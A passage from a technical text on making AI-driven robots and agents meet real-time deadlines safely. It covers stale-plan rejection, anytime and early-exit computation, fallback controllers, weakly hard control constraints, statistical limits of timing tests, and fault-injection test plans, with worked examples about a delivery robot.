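When *L* and *X* are both 500 ms, asynchronous execution shortens the average reaction time only from 1 second to 0.75 seconds, and the slowest reaction still takes 1 second. In that second, a person walking at 1.5 m/s covers 1.5 metres, while the arm keeps moving smoothly towards space that was free in the model's last observation.

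Predicting the robot's own state does not solve this. *VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, notes that the future surroundings remain unknown, so the model combines a predicted arm position with an old image. This was enough for an arm to play table-tennis rallies with a person, but a ball in flight is much more predictable than a child reaching for a toy.

Some terms in this field suggest more safety than the methods provide. *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) borrows the idea of a barrier function to join chunks of actions smoothly. The model generates a chunk by refining random numbers over several rounds. In each round, the method pulls the first few actions towards those the robot is already committed to. The pull grows stronger with each round, but it is weaker for later actions in the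 chunk and doesn't affect the last ones.

With a delay of 4 steps, the method succeeded in 68.3% of trials on simulated throwing and balancing tasks, compared with 61.4% for real-time chunking and 49.0% for naive execution. Its inference time was also more than 45% shorter than that of real-time chunking. But the barrier limits how far the new chunk departs from the old one, not how close the robot comes to an obstacle. If the old chunk is moving the arm towards someone's hand, the barrier makes the new chunk start in the same direction. Yu and colleagues state that the method does not give the formal guarantee associated with barrier functions.

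A robot can execute a chunk with a safety guarantee if it always has a checked stop ready. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) puts a fast safety layer between the model and the motors. The layer turns each chunk into a smooth path and checks, many times per chunk, whether the robot could follow the path a little further and then stop safely. If so, the robot continues; otherwise, it carries out the last stop that passed the check. The layer changes only the robot's speed along the path, because pushing the robot off the path could put it in a position unlike anything in the model's training.

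The stop is essential even when every chunk is safe. *Certify, Then Select* (Moroncelli, 2026) describes how a model can have safe actions available now and none later, like a driver who turns into a narrow dead end. Moroncelli's method samples several chunks from the model, discards any that fail a safety check and carries out the most promising of the rest. An extended version also estimates whether the model will still be able to generate safe chunks afterwards. That estimate is statistical, so a checked stop is simpler and stronger protection for a machine that can stop safely.

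### A slow model that sets the rules

A designer can also take the slow model out of moment-to-moment control. The model then only adjusts the rules or settings of a fast, predictable controller. If an update is late, the controller keeps using the existing rules or settings.

An early example is CIRCA, which Musliner and colleagues developed in the early 1990s. Its AI planner produced simple reactions, each pairing a sensor test with an action to take if the test succeeded. A scheduler checked whether a separate real-time system could run the safety-critical reactions often enough to meet their deadlines. If it could not, the planner had to revise them. Meanwhile, the real-time system kept running the previous reactions, so the planner could take as long as it needed, provided those reactions still covered the current dangers.

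Recent systems use a language model as the planner. *Harmonizing Real-Time Constraints and Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Cao, Yuan and Liu, 2026) describes RACE-Sched, which assigns jobs to machines in a factory. A short program ranks the possible assignments and picks the best in less than 0.1 ms on average. A language model writes improved versions of this program in the background, taking 77 to 114 seconds per update.

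RACE-Sched tests every new program in a simulation before using it. The new program has to beat the current one by a minimum margin, and the difference has to be unlikely to be due to chance. The system then replaces the old program in one indivisible step, so the factory never runs a mix of the two. Even a poor program can't do much harm, because it only ranks assignments that the factory's rules permit.

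On one set of larger problems, the best version of RACE-Sched produced schedules 5.3% longer than the best known ones, compared with 9.8% for the best conventional learning method. When a key machine failed in a simulated factory, RACE-Sched finished all the work in 29.6 time units, while a version with a fixed rule took 35.0. However, Cao and colleagues ran the two parts of the system in turn during the benchmarks, whereas a real factory would run both at once. The results are therefore little evidence of how well a real factory would perform in the minute or two after a breakdown, when it would still be using the old program. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the response to an entirely new kind of disturbance may be delayed by several program updates.

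### Where the language model did not help

*Agentic-V2X* (Papanikolaou-Ntais, Kaloxylos and Kanavos, 2026) tests a similar design in a simulated mobile network for vehicles. The network carries urgent data, such as remote-driving video with a 20 ms deadline, and less urgent data, such as maps. Every 10 seconds, a 7-billion-parameter language model sets each service's priority and the range within which it may vary. A simple controller adjusts the priorities within those ranges every 100 ms.

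The system checks the format and ranges of new settings, repairs small mistakes and rejects anything unsafe. If urgent traffic then gets worse for three control steps in a row, the controller returns to the previous settings, or to a set written by experts if there are none.

All 210 updates passed the format checks, which show only that the controller can use a setting, not that the setting suits the traffic. The language model did not improve the network overall. Across all runs, 70.6% of urgent data arrived on time with the language model, compared with 75.1% under a standard scheduler that gives urgent data no priority. This difference was not statistically significant. The language model did worse than the scheduler with 20 vehicles (84.4% against 95.1%) and better with 30 (65.4% against 59.8%). The logs also contain an average of 229 rollback entries per run of about 1,000 control steps,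 which suggests that many of the valid settings worked badly.

The model took 8.4 seconds on average, and at most 16.8 seconds, to produce its settings. The 10-second update interval was simulated time, but in a live network the slowest answers would have arrived after the next update was due.

*When Do LLM Agents Help?* (Zakerian, 2026) examined the value of the language model more directly. It simulated cars that send tasks, such as obstacle detection, to nearby servers. A simple rule handles urgent tasks first, in order of deadline, and sends each to the server that can finish it soonest. Language-model agents may adjust the rule's settings after every 40 tasks. Zakerian compared the rule alone, the rule with the agents, and the rule with a simple statistical method that adjusted the same settings.

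| Situation | Urgent tasks on time, rule alone | With language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden surge of urgent tasks | 75.7% | 76.3% |
| Server failure | 88.1% | 88.2% |

Under a steady load, the rule alone completed 90.2% of urgent tasks on time, and neither the agents nor the statistical method improved on it. After a server failure, the rule already sent work to the remaining servers, and the small difference in the table is not statistically significant. There was room to improve on the rule only during the surge. The agents gained about half a percentage point of the roughly seven that a perfect scheduler could have gained, and the statistical method gained nothing.

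Even that gain may not occur in practice. The agents' calls took 3.0 seconds on average, and 5% took more than 4.3 seconds. Zakerian used stored replies in the main experiments and notes that, at realistic rates, a new reply would arrive too late for its intended tasks. The scheduler would then keep its last settings, and a short surge might end before the new ones arrived.

These results don't make the design unsafe, because the fast controller meets its deadlines whether or not the model answers. A designer can also measure exactly what the model adds by switching it off, and that may well be nothing for a system whose load hardly changes.

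### Rejecting a late plan

Each of these designs needs a way to detect a late answer, because acting on an old plan as if it were new is more dangerous than having no plan. The fast part of the system should do this check, since the slow part may have failed.

The first requirement is to timestamp each plan with the time of the sensor reading it is based on. If the model stamps the plan when it finishes, a plan based on a six-second-old image looks new. The robot should also use its own clock, because a data centre's clock may differ from it by more than the delay being measured. The robot can number each request, record when it took the image, and look up that time when an answer with the same number arrives. After a retry, the numbers also let the robot discard the answer to request 7 if it arrives after the answer to request 8.

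The second requirement is an expiry time, which the designer can derive from the hazard. Suppose a robot arm keeps at least 0.4 metres away from people's hands, and a hand can move at 2 m/s. An image is too old after 200 ms, even before subtracting the time the arm needs to stop. With an inference time of 500 ms, every action would expire before it arrived. A longer buffer wouldn't help, so the arm needs a separate, faster sensor that detects hands.

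The third is a recheck against the current state. Suppose the delivery robot takes its sensor readings at 10.0 seconds and expects to start the new plan at 10.5 seconds, 1 metre further on. If the check takes 50 ms, the plan has to arrive by 10.45 seconds. The robot then compares its measured position and speed with the plan's starting values, and repeats the obstacle check with its newest readings. If the robot has slowed down for a pedestrian and is 30 centimetres short of the expected position, it rejects the plan, even though the plan arrived on time. It then follows its old plan by braking, and asks for a new plan that starts from where it now expects to be.

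The robot should not start a plan that arrives too late, because by then the robot is already braking and its position and speed no longer match the plan's first step. A fast planner could connect the robot's current state to the late plan, but that connection is a new plan and needs its own check.

Rules and settings stay valid for longer than movements, but they still need an expiry time if a change in conditions could make them unsafe. Zakerian's scheduler can keep its last settings indefinitely because every permitted setting is acceptable in any traffic. But suppose a language model raises the delivery robot's speed limit to 2 m/s in an empty park, and the connection fails just before a nearby school lets its pupils out. If the robot keeps the last setting, it will drive at full speed among the children. The higher limit should therefore last only for a fixed time, after which the robot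 returns to a slow default speed unless the model has renewed it.

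## Getting a usable answer from limited thinking time

A late plan does little harm if the robot has a checked stop ready, but a robot that keeps stopping delivers nothing. Often the agent could have produced a rougher plan in time. Graceful degradation means that a system short of time gives up quality in a planned order and keeps what matters most. For the delivery robot, the order might be:

1. It takes a longer route than necessary.
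2. It brakes and turns less smoothly.
3. It drives more slowly, which gives the planner more time.
4. It stops, and the delivery is late.

It never gives up the clear distance it needs to stop, or the monitor and fallback controller that protect that distance.

If the designer doesn't choose the order, the hardware determines it. Mei and colleagues tested a small computer on which a language model slowed the camera task because the two shared memory. A robot built that way might lose track of obstacles while its long-range planner kept running. *Real-Time scheduling* (2015) recommends preparing for degraded operation even when analysis shows that every deadline will be met.

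### Algorithms that improve with time

An anytime algorithm can stop early and still return a usable answer, which improves with more time. Its performance profile gives the expected quality of the answer for each amount of computing time. Suppose the delivery robot waits at the kerb while it plans a route:

| Planning time | Journey time | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 100 s | 101 s |
| 5 s | 90 s | 95 s |
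| 30 s | 88 s | 118 s |

The robot should stop planning after about 5 seconds, although a better route exists. The profile describes typical problems, so it doesn't limit how bad a single answer can be.

An interruptible algorithm can stop at any moment, whereas a contract algorithm must be given its computing time in advance and may return nothing useful if stopped early. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) explains how to build an interruptible system from a contract algorithm by running it repeatedly, for twice as long each time.

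Suppose the runs take 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, so they finish after 1, 3, 7 and 15 seconds. If the robot needs an answer after 14.9 seconds, the 8-second run is unfinished and the best available answer comes from the 4-second run. If the deadline had been set in advance, the planner could have used all 14.9 seconds for a single run, about 3.7 times as long as the 4-second run. Once the first run has finished, this ratio never exceeds 4.

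Doubling is the best choice. If each run is *r* times as long as the previous one, the worst ratio approaches

*r*² / (*r* − 1)

This is 4 for *r* = 2 and 4.5 for both *r* = 1.5 and *r* = 3. According to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), under mild assumptions only doubling schedules achieve the optimum of 4.

Predicting when the interruption will come can reduce the ratio of total time to the length of the longest finished run. If the robot expects to need an answer after 12 seconds, it can use runs of 0.8, 1.6, 3.2 and 6.4 seconds, which finish at exactly that time. The ratio is then about 1.9, and the worst case is still 4 if the prediction is wrong. But a slightly early interruption removes most of the benefit. If it comes after 11.9 seconds, the robot has only the answer from the 3.2-second run, and the ratio rises to about 3.7. Angelopoulos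 and colleagues show that when the prediction is a spread of likely times instead of a single time, a suitable schedule can achieve an average ratio of about 2.77.

The factor of 4 applies to computing time, not to the quality of the answer. With the profile in the table, having only a quarter of the time lowers quality slightly, but a planner that needs at least 5 seconds to find any route would still have no route after 14.9 seconds. If the deadline is known in advance, the robot should skip the repeated runs and give the whole time to one. Restarting has an advantage in a changing world, though, because each run can begin from new sensor readings.

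A language model that reasons before it answers is similar to a contract algorithm, since it usually produces no usable answer until it finishes. To use it in a doubling schedule, the designer has to cap the tokens in each run, and the model has to answer within that cap.

### Mandatory and optional work

Imprecise computation divides each task into a mandatory part, which produces an acceptable answer, and an optional part, which improves it. To guarantee an acceptable answer, the designer has to bound only the mandatory part's running time and show that it always finishes on time. Liu, Lin and colleagues (1991) describe the technique in *Algorithms for scheduling imprecise computations* as a way to prevent timing faults and degrade gracefully. *Scheduling Periodic Jobs That Allow Imprecise Results* applies it to tasks that repeat, such as a robot's planner.

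This can rescue the planner in the earlier scheduling example. The planner needed 30 ms in every 100 ms, which no longer fitted once the designer used the proven bounds of 4 ms for the monitor and 8 ms for the controller. Suppose the planner can find a safe path that ends in a stop within 10 ms, and spends the other 20 ms shortening and smoothing it. Response-time analysis for the 10 ms part gives

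10 + 5 × 4 + 2 × 8 = 46 ms

so the robot always has a safe path well before the deadline. Even if the other tasks take their full proven bounds every time, 18 ms remain for improving it. Mixed-criticality scheduling would drop the whole planner in such an overload, whereas here the robot only loses some of the polish.

The main difficulty is finding a useful mandatory part. A path search can look first for any safe path and then for a shorter one, but the first few sentences of a language model's reasoning are rarely an acceptable plan.

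### Networks with early exits

A neural network can be divided in the same way if the developer adds outputs partway through it. In *Scheduling Real-time Deep Learning Services as Imprecise Computations*, Yao, Hao and colleagues (2020) group the layers of an image network into stages. After each stage, a small extra layer gives an answer and a confidence, which is the estimated probability that the answer is correct. The first stage is mandatory and the rest are optional. An image of an empty sky needs fewer stages than one of a crowded street.

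The scheduler uses the worst-case time of each stage to choose how many stages to run on each image, maximizing total confidence while meeting every deadline. To do this, it has to estimate how much another stage would raise confidence. The most accurate rule Yao and colleagues tried for this estimate assumes that each stage halves the remaining doubt.

Suppose two images are due in 30 ms and each stage of the network takes 10 ms. After one stage on each image, the network's confidence is 90% for the first and 50% for the second. One more stage should raise confidence to 95% for the first or 75% for the second, so the scheduler uses the last 10 ms on the second image.

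In experiments by Yao and colleagues, the method raised overall accuracy by 10% to 20% with almost no missed deadlines. The timing is only as reliable as the worst-case time assumed for each stage, which is hard to prove on a GPU. The accuracy is an average, and a network can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. If it labels a pedestrian as a lamp post with 95% confidence, the scheduler will give the remaining time to other images. Yao and colleagues note that a designer can give important tasks more weight, but that requires identifying the important images beforehand.

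Other early-exit networks stop as soon as they are confident enough, regardless of how much time has passed. This lowers the average running time but not the longest, because a difficult image still passes through every layer. Chen, Chen and colleagues, in *Deadline-Guarded Edge Inference with FPGA Preemption*, tested such a network and found that only about 26% of images left early. Its accuracy was about 60% when late answers counted as failures, compared with 76% for the ordinary network without a deadline. They used standard training settings and acknowledge that tuning might reduce this loss of accuracy.

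To meet a deadline, an agent must stop computing when time runs out and have an answer available by then. *You Only Look Once at Anytime (AnytimeYOLO)* (2025) studies early exits for object detection, which a robot could use this way.

### Smaller stand-in models

Chen and colleagues run the main network unchanged on a GPU and keep a smaller network ready on an FPGA, a separate chip whose running time hardly varies. Both chips receive each image at the same time, but the FPGA waits. At a set point in the main network, a controller checks the elapsed time and the state of the hardware and predicts when the network will finish. If the predicted finish is too late, the controller stops the main network and starts the smaller one.

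Checking late makes the prediction more reliable but leaves less time for the stand-in. For an image classifier with a 16 ms deadline, these were the choices:

| Time of the check | Stand-in's running time | Stand-in's accuracy relative to the main network |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 ms | 11.7 ms | 99% |
| 6.6 ms | 4.5 ms | 95% |
| 11.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 89% |
| 13.8 ms | 0.7 ms | 68% |

The check at 11.6 ms worked best when the classifier had the FPGA to itself, because the system then rarely replaced a good answer unnecessarily. The share of late results fell from 10% to 0.5% for the classifier, from 15% to 1.7% for an object detector, and from 20% to 1.0% for a network that finds objects in lidar data.

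The system still misses some deadlines, although Chen and colleagues describe it as guaranteeing them. At 60 images a second, a 0.5% miss rate means a late result about every three seconds. The controller sometimes wrongly predicts that the main network will finish on time. Stand-ins can also block one another. When three networks shared the FPGA and the controller checked each as early as possible, about 13% of the classifier's requests for a stand-in failed because the chip was busy, and 3.4% of its results were late.

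For a single network, a designer could skip the prediction, run the stand-in every time, and use its answer whenever the main network is late. This uses more power, but only the stand-in then needs a proven time bound. The robot must also be safe with the stand-in's less accurate answers, since an overload could force it to rely on them for many images in a row.

### A fast language model beside a slow one

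A token cap can leave the agent without an action, which was the usual result when Wen and colleagues cut off their reasoning model. A method for making the model account for its token budget shortened its answers only slightly.

AgileThinker, an alternative presented in November 2025, runs two language models in parallel. A planning model reasons for as long as it needs while the game moves on. Near the end of each step, a fast model reads the latest game state and whatever the planning model has written so far, then chooses an action. In the snake game, the planning model's unfinished reasoning showed that the nearest food led into a trap, so the fast model headed for safer food.

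The fast model working alone scored 0.89 on the easiest games and 0.15 on the hardest, while AgileThinker scored 0.88 and 0.50. When the time per step shrank from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, AgileThinker's score fell from 0.90 to 0.58, and the score of the planning model alone fell to nearly zero.

Wen and colleagues also ran the games in real time, with six minutes per step:

| Game | Fast model alone | Planning model alone | AgileThinker |
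|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a road | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Steering a snake | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Cooking with a partner | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.89 |

Six minutes is far too long for a delivery robot, though it might suit a slow industrial process. The best division of time also varied between games. The fast model needed about 5,000 tokens per step in the road-crossing game but only about 2,000 in the others, and it did badly with 500. A designer would have to measure the best division for each task.

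The design resembles the side-by-side arrangement of Musliner and colleagues, but its fast part is also a language model. The cap on how much this model writes does not limit how bad its choice can be. On a real machine, the two models together would serve as the agent, and a monitor and fallback controller would still have to supervise them.

### Training a model to watch the clock

In AgileThinker, the designer decides how much time the fast model gets. Schneider and colleagues, in work from November 2026, trained a single model to decide for itself when to stop thinking. They used Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and two games, Snake and Frogger, in which a frog crosses a busy road. Each game advanced after a fixed number of tokens. They combined three techniques:

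- The model trains in games that keep moving while it reasons, so it experiences the cost of delay.
- Each new state of the game enters the model's text in the middle of its reasoning, so the model can change its mind before it acts.
- The time per step shrinks during training. It starts at 1,600 tokens and, if the target is 50, falls by about a fifth every 40 training steps.

The techniques were introduced one at a time in Snake to measure what each adds. The table gives the share of the possible reward that the model earned.

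| Training | Familiar tasks, 200 tokens per step | Familiar tasks, 50 tokens | New task, 200 tokens | New task, 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, in a game that waits | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| With a moving game | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| With new states during reasoning as well | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| With shrinking time as well | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

The moving game made the largest difference at 50 tokens. New states during reasoning helped most at 200 tokens, probably because the model then had enough time to use them. Gradually shrinking the time helped a lot on familiar tasks at 50 tokens but hardly at all on the new task. Since each row builds on the one above, a different order might have changed how much each technique appeared to help.

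Across both games, the fully trained model kept most of its reward under high time pressure, while the model with ordinary training lost nearly all of it. The reasons for failure differed too. These are the results for a new Frogger task with 50 tokens per step:

| Training | Failed by not acting in time | Failed by a wrong move | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Forced to act when its tokens run out | 0% | 75.8% | 24.2% |
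| All three techniques | 19.0% | 11.7% | 69.3% |

The model that had to act when its tokens ran out met every deadline but lost three games out of four. Meeting every deadline is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe if it needs more time to choose well.

Real-time training is a large improvement, but the fully trained model still lost 31% of these games, and 5% even with 400 tokens per step. These figures are averages over about 2,000 games, and the training doesn't limit how long the model thinks in any one game. Schneider and colleagues point out that shrinking the time requires controlling how fast the world moves, which is possible only in a simulator. They also tested only one small model in simple games.

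In Schneider and colleagues' comparison, AgileThinker earned an average of only 18% of the possible reward on new tasks, against 83% for real-time training. This is consistent with the earlier results, because AgileThinker's fast model needs time to read and reason, and Wen and colleagues allowed at least 4,000 tokens per step, ten times the most that Schneider and colleagues allowed. At 24 ms per token, 50 tokens take 1.2 seconds and 4,000 take 96 seconds, so the newer experiment is also much closer to conditions on a pavement.

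### How many misses a control loop survives

Even with these methods, some answers will be late. A control loop, which measures the machine and corrects it many times a second, can often keep working despite a few missing commands. *Real-Time scheduling* notes that allowing some misses can even improve control. A controller that must never be late may have to run less often, which makes every correction slower.

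A weakly hard limit specifies how many missed deadlines are acceptable, and in what pattern. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (Vreman, Pazzaglia and colleagues, 2021) uses (*m*,*k*) for a limit of at most *m* misses in any *k* consecutive runs. Readers have to check the definition, because *Convergence Rate Abstractions for Weakly-Hard Real-Time Control* (2019) uses (*m*,*K*) for at least *m* successful runs in any *K*. For example, (1,10) allows one miss in ten under the first definition and nine under the second.

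The number of missed deadlines a machine can tolerate depends on what it does when no new command arrives. It can set the command to zero, for example so that the motor stops pushing, or hold the last command. Holding often happens by default, because the old value is still in the memory that the motor reads. *Leveraging Weakly-hard Constraints for Improving System Fault Tolerance* (2020) also assumes that the last command is held.

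Suppose a two-wheeled robot falls over if it leans more than 10 degrees. In each control period, its lean changes from *x* to

1.5*x* + *u*

where *u* is the motor command. The controller sets *u* = −*x*, so every command that arrives on time halves the lean. The robot starts at 4 degrees, and one command brings it to 2 degrees. Then the controller starts missing its deadlines.

| Misses in a row | Lean with the command at zero | Lean with the last command held |
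|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2° | 2° |
| 1 | 3° | −1° |
| 2 | 4.5° | −5.5° |
| 3 | 6.8° | −12.3° (fallen) |
| 4 | 10.1° (fallen) | |

After one missed deadline, holding the last command works better than zeroing it, because the old command is still pushing the robot upright. If the misses continue, that command pushes the robot over the other way. The robot survives three misses in a row with zeroing but only two with holding. But for a car driving at a steady speed, holding the last throttle command is usually gentler than cutting the power.

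Frequent misses can also make the robot fall, even without a long run of them. If the robot uses zeroing and every on-time command is followed by two misses, its lean grows by a factor of 0.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 1.125 every three periods. It falls during the eighth group of three periods, although it never misses more than two commands in a row. With a limit of (3,10), it stays up, because three misses in a row are always followed by seven on-time commands.

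The designer must also decide what to do with the late computation. The system can stop it and start afresh, or let it finish in the next period and skip the run that was due then. If a network temporarily needs 1.2 periods for each answer, stopping it every time leaves the robot with no new commands during that time. Letting it finish gives the robot a command every second period, though each is based on older measurements.

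Vreman and colleagues analyse these choices together. They use one matrix for the effect of an on-time run on the machine, another for the effect of a miss, and a third for a late finish if the system allows it. A graph describes every sequence of hits and misses that the limit permits. The machine is stable if the combined effect shrinks in the long run for every permitted sequence. The method assumes that the machine responds linearly. Stability means only that disturbances eventually die away, so the designer must separately check that the robot never leans past 10 degrees while they do.

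A weakly hard limit also has to be proved or enforced. A low average miss rate isn't enough, because misses can come in bursts like those Kang measured, and this robot would fall at the fourth miss in a row. If there is no useful bound on the controller's running time, the monitor can enforce the limit by counting consecutive misses and switching to the fallback controller after the third. But a robot that already leans 4 degrees when the misses begin survives only two, so the monitor has to check the lean as well as the count.

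## Testing and arguing that deadlines are met

Before a machine goes into service, someone other than its designer should check the argument that it will respond in time. Engineers call this argument and its evidence a safety case. For an AI agent, the safety case includes both proofs and measurements, and the reviewer has to know which claims each can support.

### The evidence for each claim

| Claim | Evidence to ask for | Common weakness |
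|---|---|---|
| The deadline comes from the hazard | A calculation from top speed, weakest braking and every delay between sensor and brakes | The designer took the deadline from the model's own running times |
| The monitor and fallback controller have a known maximum running time | A static bound and the hardware model behind it | The "bound" is the longest time in a test |
| Both finish on time despite other tasks | A response-time calculation that includes locks, uninterruptible segments and memory traffic | The calculation leaves out task switching or logging |
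| The fallback controller takes over early enough | The switching proof, with evidence for each assumption | The recoverable set assumes dry ground |
| The agent seldom needs the fallback | Miss rates, longest bursts of misses and handovers per hour, from separate runs | All the data come from one long run on a cool, idle machine |

Safety depends on the first four claims. The last claim is about how useful the agent is, so the reviewer can accept statistical evidence for it.

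The reviewer should also check that the rows agree with one another. The delivery robot's switching distance of 2.32 metres is based on brakes that act within 100 ms. If a workshop fits brakes that need 300 ms, the monitor has to switch 0.4 metres earlier, even though the software is the same.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose an agent meets its deadline in all of *N* independent trials. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

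(1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*N*

If the true rate were higher than that, more than 95% of such tests would have found at least one miss.

| Miss rate to show | Clean trials needed | Average time between misses at ten decisions a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 seconds |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 28 hours |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 3.2 years |

A miss rate of one in a million is far too high for an emergency stop. At that rate, a robot that makes 10 decisions per second would average almost one late decision a day, and a fleet of 1,000 such robots would average one every 100 seconds.

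If the test finds one miss, the bound rises to about 4.7/*N*. If the team then fixes the cause, it has to restart the count from zero, because the earlier trials tested different software.

### Why consecutive cycles are poor evidence

The formula requires independent trials, but consecutive cycles of one machine are not independent. Misses can come in bursts, as Kang found on Jetson boards.

Suppose that one time in fifty, a robot starts up with its memory running at a slow clock speed, and its planner then misses a quarter of its deadlines during that run. After every other start-up, it misses none. The overall miss rate is 0.5%. A team that starts the robot once and records three million cycles has a 98% chance of seeing no misses. It would then claim a miss rate below one in a million, when the overall rate is 5,000 times that.

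The team should count separate runs instead. It could divide the same three million cycles into 300 runs of 10,000 cycles, each about 17 minutes long, and restart the robot before each run. If no run contains a miss, the team can claim that at most 1% of runs contain one. The evidence supports this claim, though it sounds much weaker. The 300 start-ups would also almost certainly have exposed the slow clock.

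Besides restarting the system between runs, testers should vary the temperature, route, load and network quality roughly as they vary on real journeys, because 300 runs in a cool laboratory don't show how quickly the system responds on a hot afternoon. Some runs should also last a full working day, because a language model slows down as its context grows.

### Failure rates too low to test

Aircraft controls have to be far more reliable than any of this testing can show. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If it processes ten inputs a second, the probability of failure per input must be below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. The expected time to the first failure in a test would be about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. With 10,000 copies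 running in parallel, it would still be 114 years.

Butler and Finelli, of NASA, also examine two ways around the problem. One is to extrapolate from how the failure rate has fallen as programmers removed bugs. In an experiment they cite, one program's probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first correction to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take an average of 340,000 years.

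The other approach is to combine several less reliable programs and multiply their failure rates, which works only if the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

The same objection applies to an agent with a fallback. If the agent is late once in 1,000 cycles and the fallback controller once in 10,000, the designer can't conclude that both are late only once in 10 million, because an overheated chip or busy memory could delay both at once.

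Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". A strong safety claim therefore has to rest on the monitor, the switch and the fallback controller rather than on tests of the agent. These three components are small enough for engineers to bound their running times and prove that they act in time.

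A proof also makes it easier to defend multiplying the two probabilities, because whether the proof is flawed doesn't depend on the agent's delays. Suppose the agent needs the fallback in one of every 1,000 situations, and the reviewers think there is a 1% chance that the proof is flawed. Even if a flawed fallback failed every time, the chance that the agent would need the fallback in the next situation and the fallback would fail is one in 100,000. But the 1% is the reviewers' judgement, and no experiment can confirm it.

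Testing the fallback is still worthwhile because it can expose a wrong assumption in the proof. It is also more practical than testing every cycle, because handovers are rare. Suppose a robot needs its fallback once a day, and the designer wants to show that the fallback fails at most once in ten years, or 3,650 handovers. That requires about 11,000 handovers without a failure, which takes about eight days at one a minute. The result is valid only if the staged hazards resemble real ones. Even at that failure rate, a fleet of 1,000 robots could have a failure about every four days.

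### Making the planner fail on purpose

Some faults are too rare to rely on seeing in a test, so engineers cause them deliberately, a method called fault injection. In *AVFI*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) delayed the commands of a neural network that drove a car through a simulated city. Traffic violations per kilometre rose significantly as they increased the delay to a maximum of 30 frames, or 2 seconds. Their tool can also drop commands, deliver them in the wrong order, or pause the network and replay its old output. It records the time from a fault to the first violation, which a designer can compare with the time a handover takes.

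A brief fault may have no visible effect. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), random corrupted outputs never led to a hazardous situation, although the car was more vulnerable to several errors than to one. In one case the car sped up and then braked to compensate. These faults made outputs wrong rather than late, but a single late plan could also go unnoticed if a good one soon replaces it. Testers should therefore also inject delays that last for many cycles.

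Where testers inject the delay also matters. *FaultGene* (2026) describes tests that connect real driving hardware to a simulator, delay the timestamps on sensor data, and flip bits in the processor and the GPU. A false timestamp shows whether the software rejects old data, but it doesn't heat the chip or keep the memory busy, so the test plan also needs real load.

Engineers disagree about how to create that load. Electronic Design's *Don't Do It* (2026), by an engineer at a company that sells development tools, argues that artificial interference cannot reproduce real contention, and recommends testing the actual hardware under realistic load. Aromolo and colleagues instead flooded the memory with requests. It makes sense to test with both kinds of load, because the realistic one may never include the worst combination of programs, and the artificial one may miss effects that only real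 programs cause.

A test plan for the delivery robot could include these conditions:

| Condition | How to create it | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Longest inputs | Fill the prompt to its limit, clear the cached context and add text that prolongs the model's reasoning | The robot stops safely if no plan arrives |
| Hot hardware | Heat the robot to its highest permitted temperature until the chip slows down | The monitor and fallback controller stay within their time bounds |
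| Competing jobs | Run every other program at full load, then flood the memory | The same |
| Lost network | Cut the connection before a request and halfway through an answer, then restore it | The robot rejects the answer that arrives late |

Testers should then delay, hang and kill the planner at every stage of replanning, because the three faults can have different effects. A delayed planner may deliver its plan just before or just after the deadline, where small programming errors matter most. A hung planner may still send "I'm alive" messages from another part of the program, so a watchdog doesn't react. A killed planner can leave a kernel running on the GPU.

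| When the fault occurs | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Reading the sensors | The planner puts a new timestamp on old data |
| Running the model | The model keeps the memory busy after its time is up |
| Checking the plan | The robot carries out an unchecked plan |
| Storing the plan | The robot reads a half-written plan |
| Switching to the new plan | The robot mixes steps from both plans |
| Handing over to the fallback | A late command from the agent reaches the motors after the fallback has started braking |
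| Returning control to the agent | The agent resumes a plan it made before the handover |

With three faults, seven stages and four conditions, there are 84 combinations, few enough to automate and repeat for every new version.

A particularly useful test is to kill the planner while it is storing a plan. If the planner holds a lock at that moment, a monitor that needs the same lock may wait forever. Priority inheritance won't help, because a killed task can't release the lock even if its priority is raised. The designer can avoid this by letting the monitor read plans without a lock, or by having the operating system release the locks of killed tasks.

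The tests should also start each fault at the worst moment. For the delivery robot, this is just after a check has passed, when the robot is at top speed and 2.33 metres from a padded obstacle. The brakes must act within 160 ms of that check. If they take 170 ms, the test has failed, even if the robot stops before hitting the obstacle.

### What to log and when to test again

The robot should keep recording its timing in service, because the tests may have missed a condition that occurs on real journeys. A useful log contains:

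- the time of the sensor reading behind each plan, and when the robot requested, received and started the plan
- the model version, the length of the prompt and the number of tokens in the answer
- the longest response times of the monitor and the fallback controller
- every missed deadline, and how many came in a row
- the reason for each handover, the robot's state, and the time until the brakes acted
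- the temperature, the power mode, the measured clock speeds and the programs running

Logging takes processor time and memory, so the designer has to include it in the schedulability calculation and leave it on during the tests.

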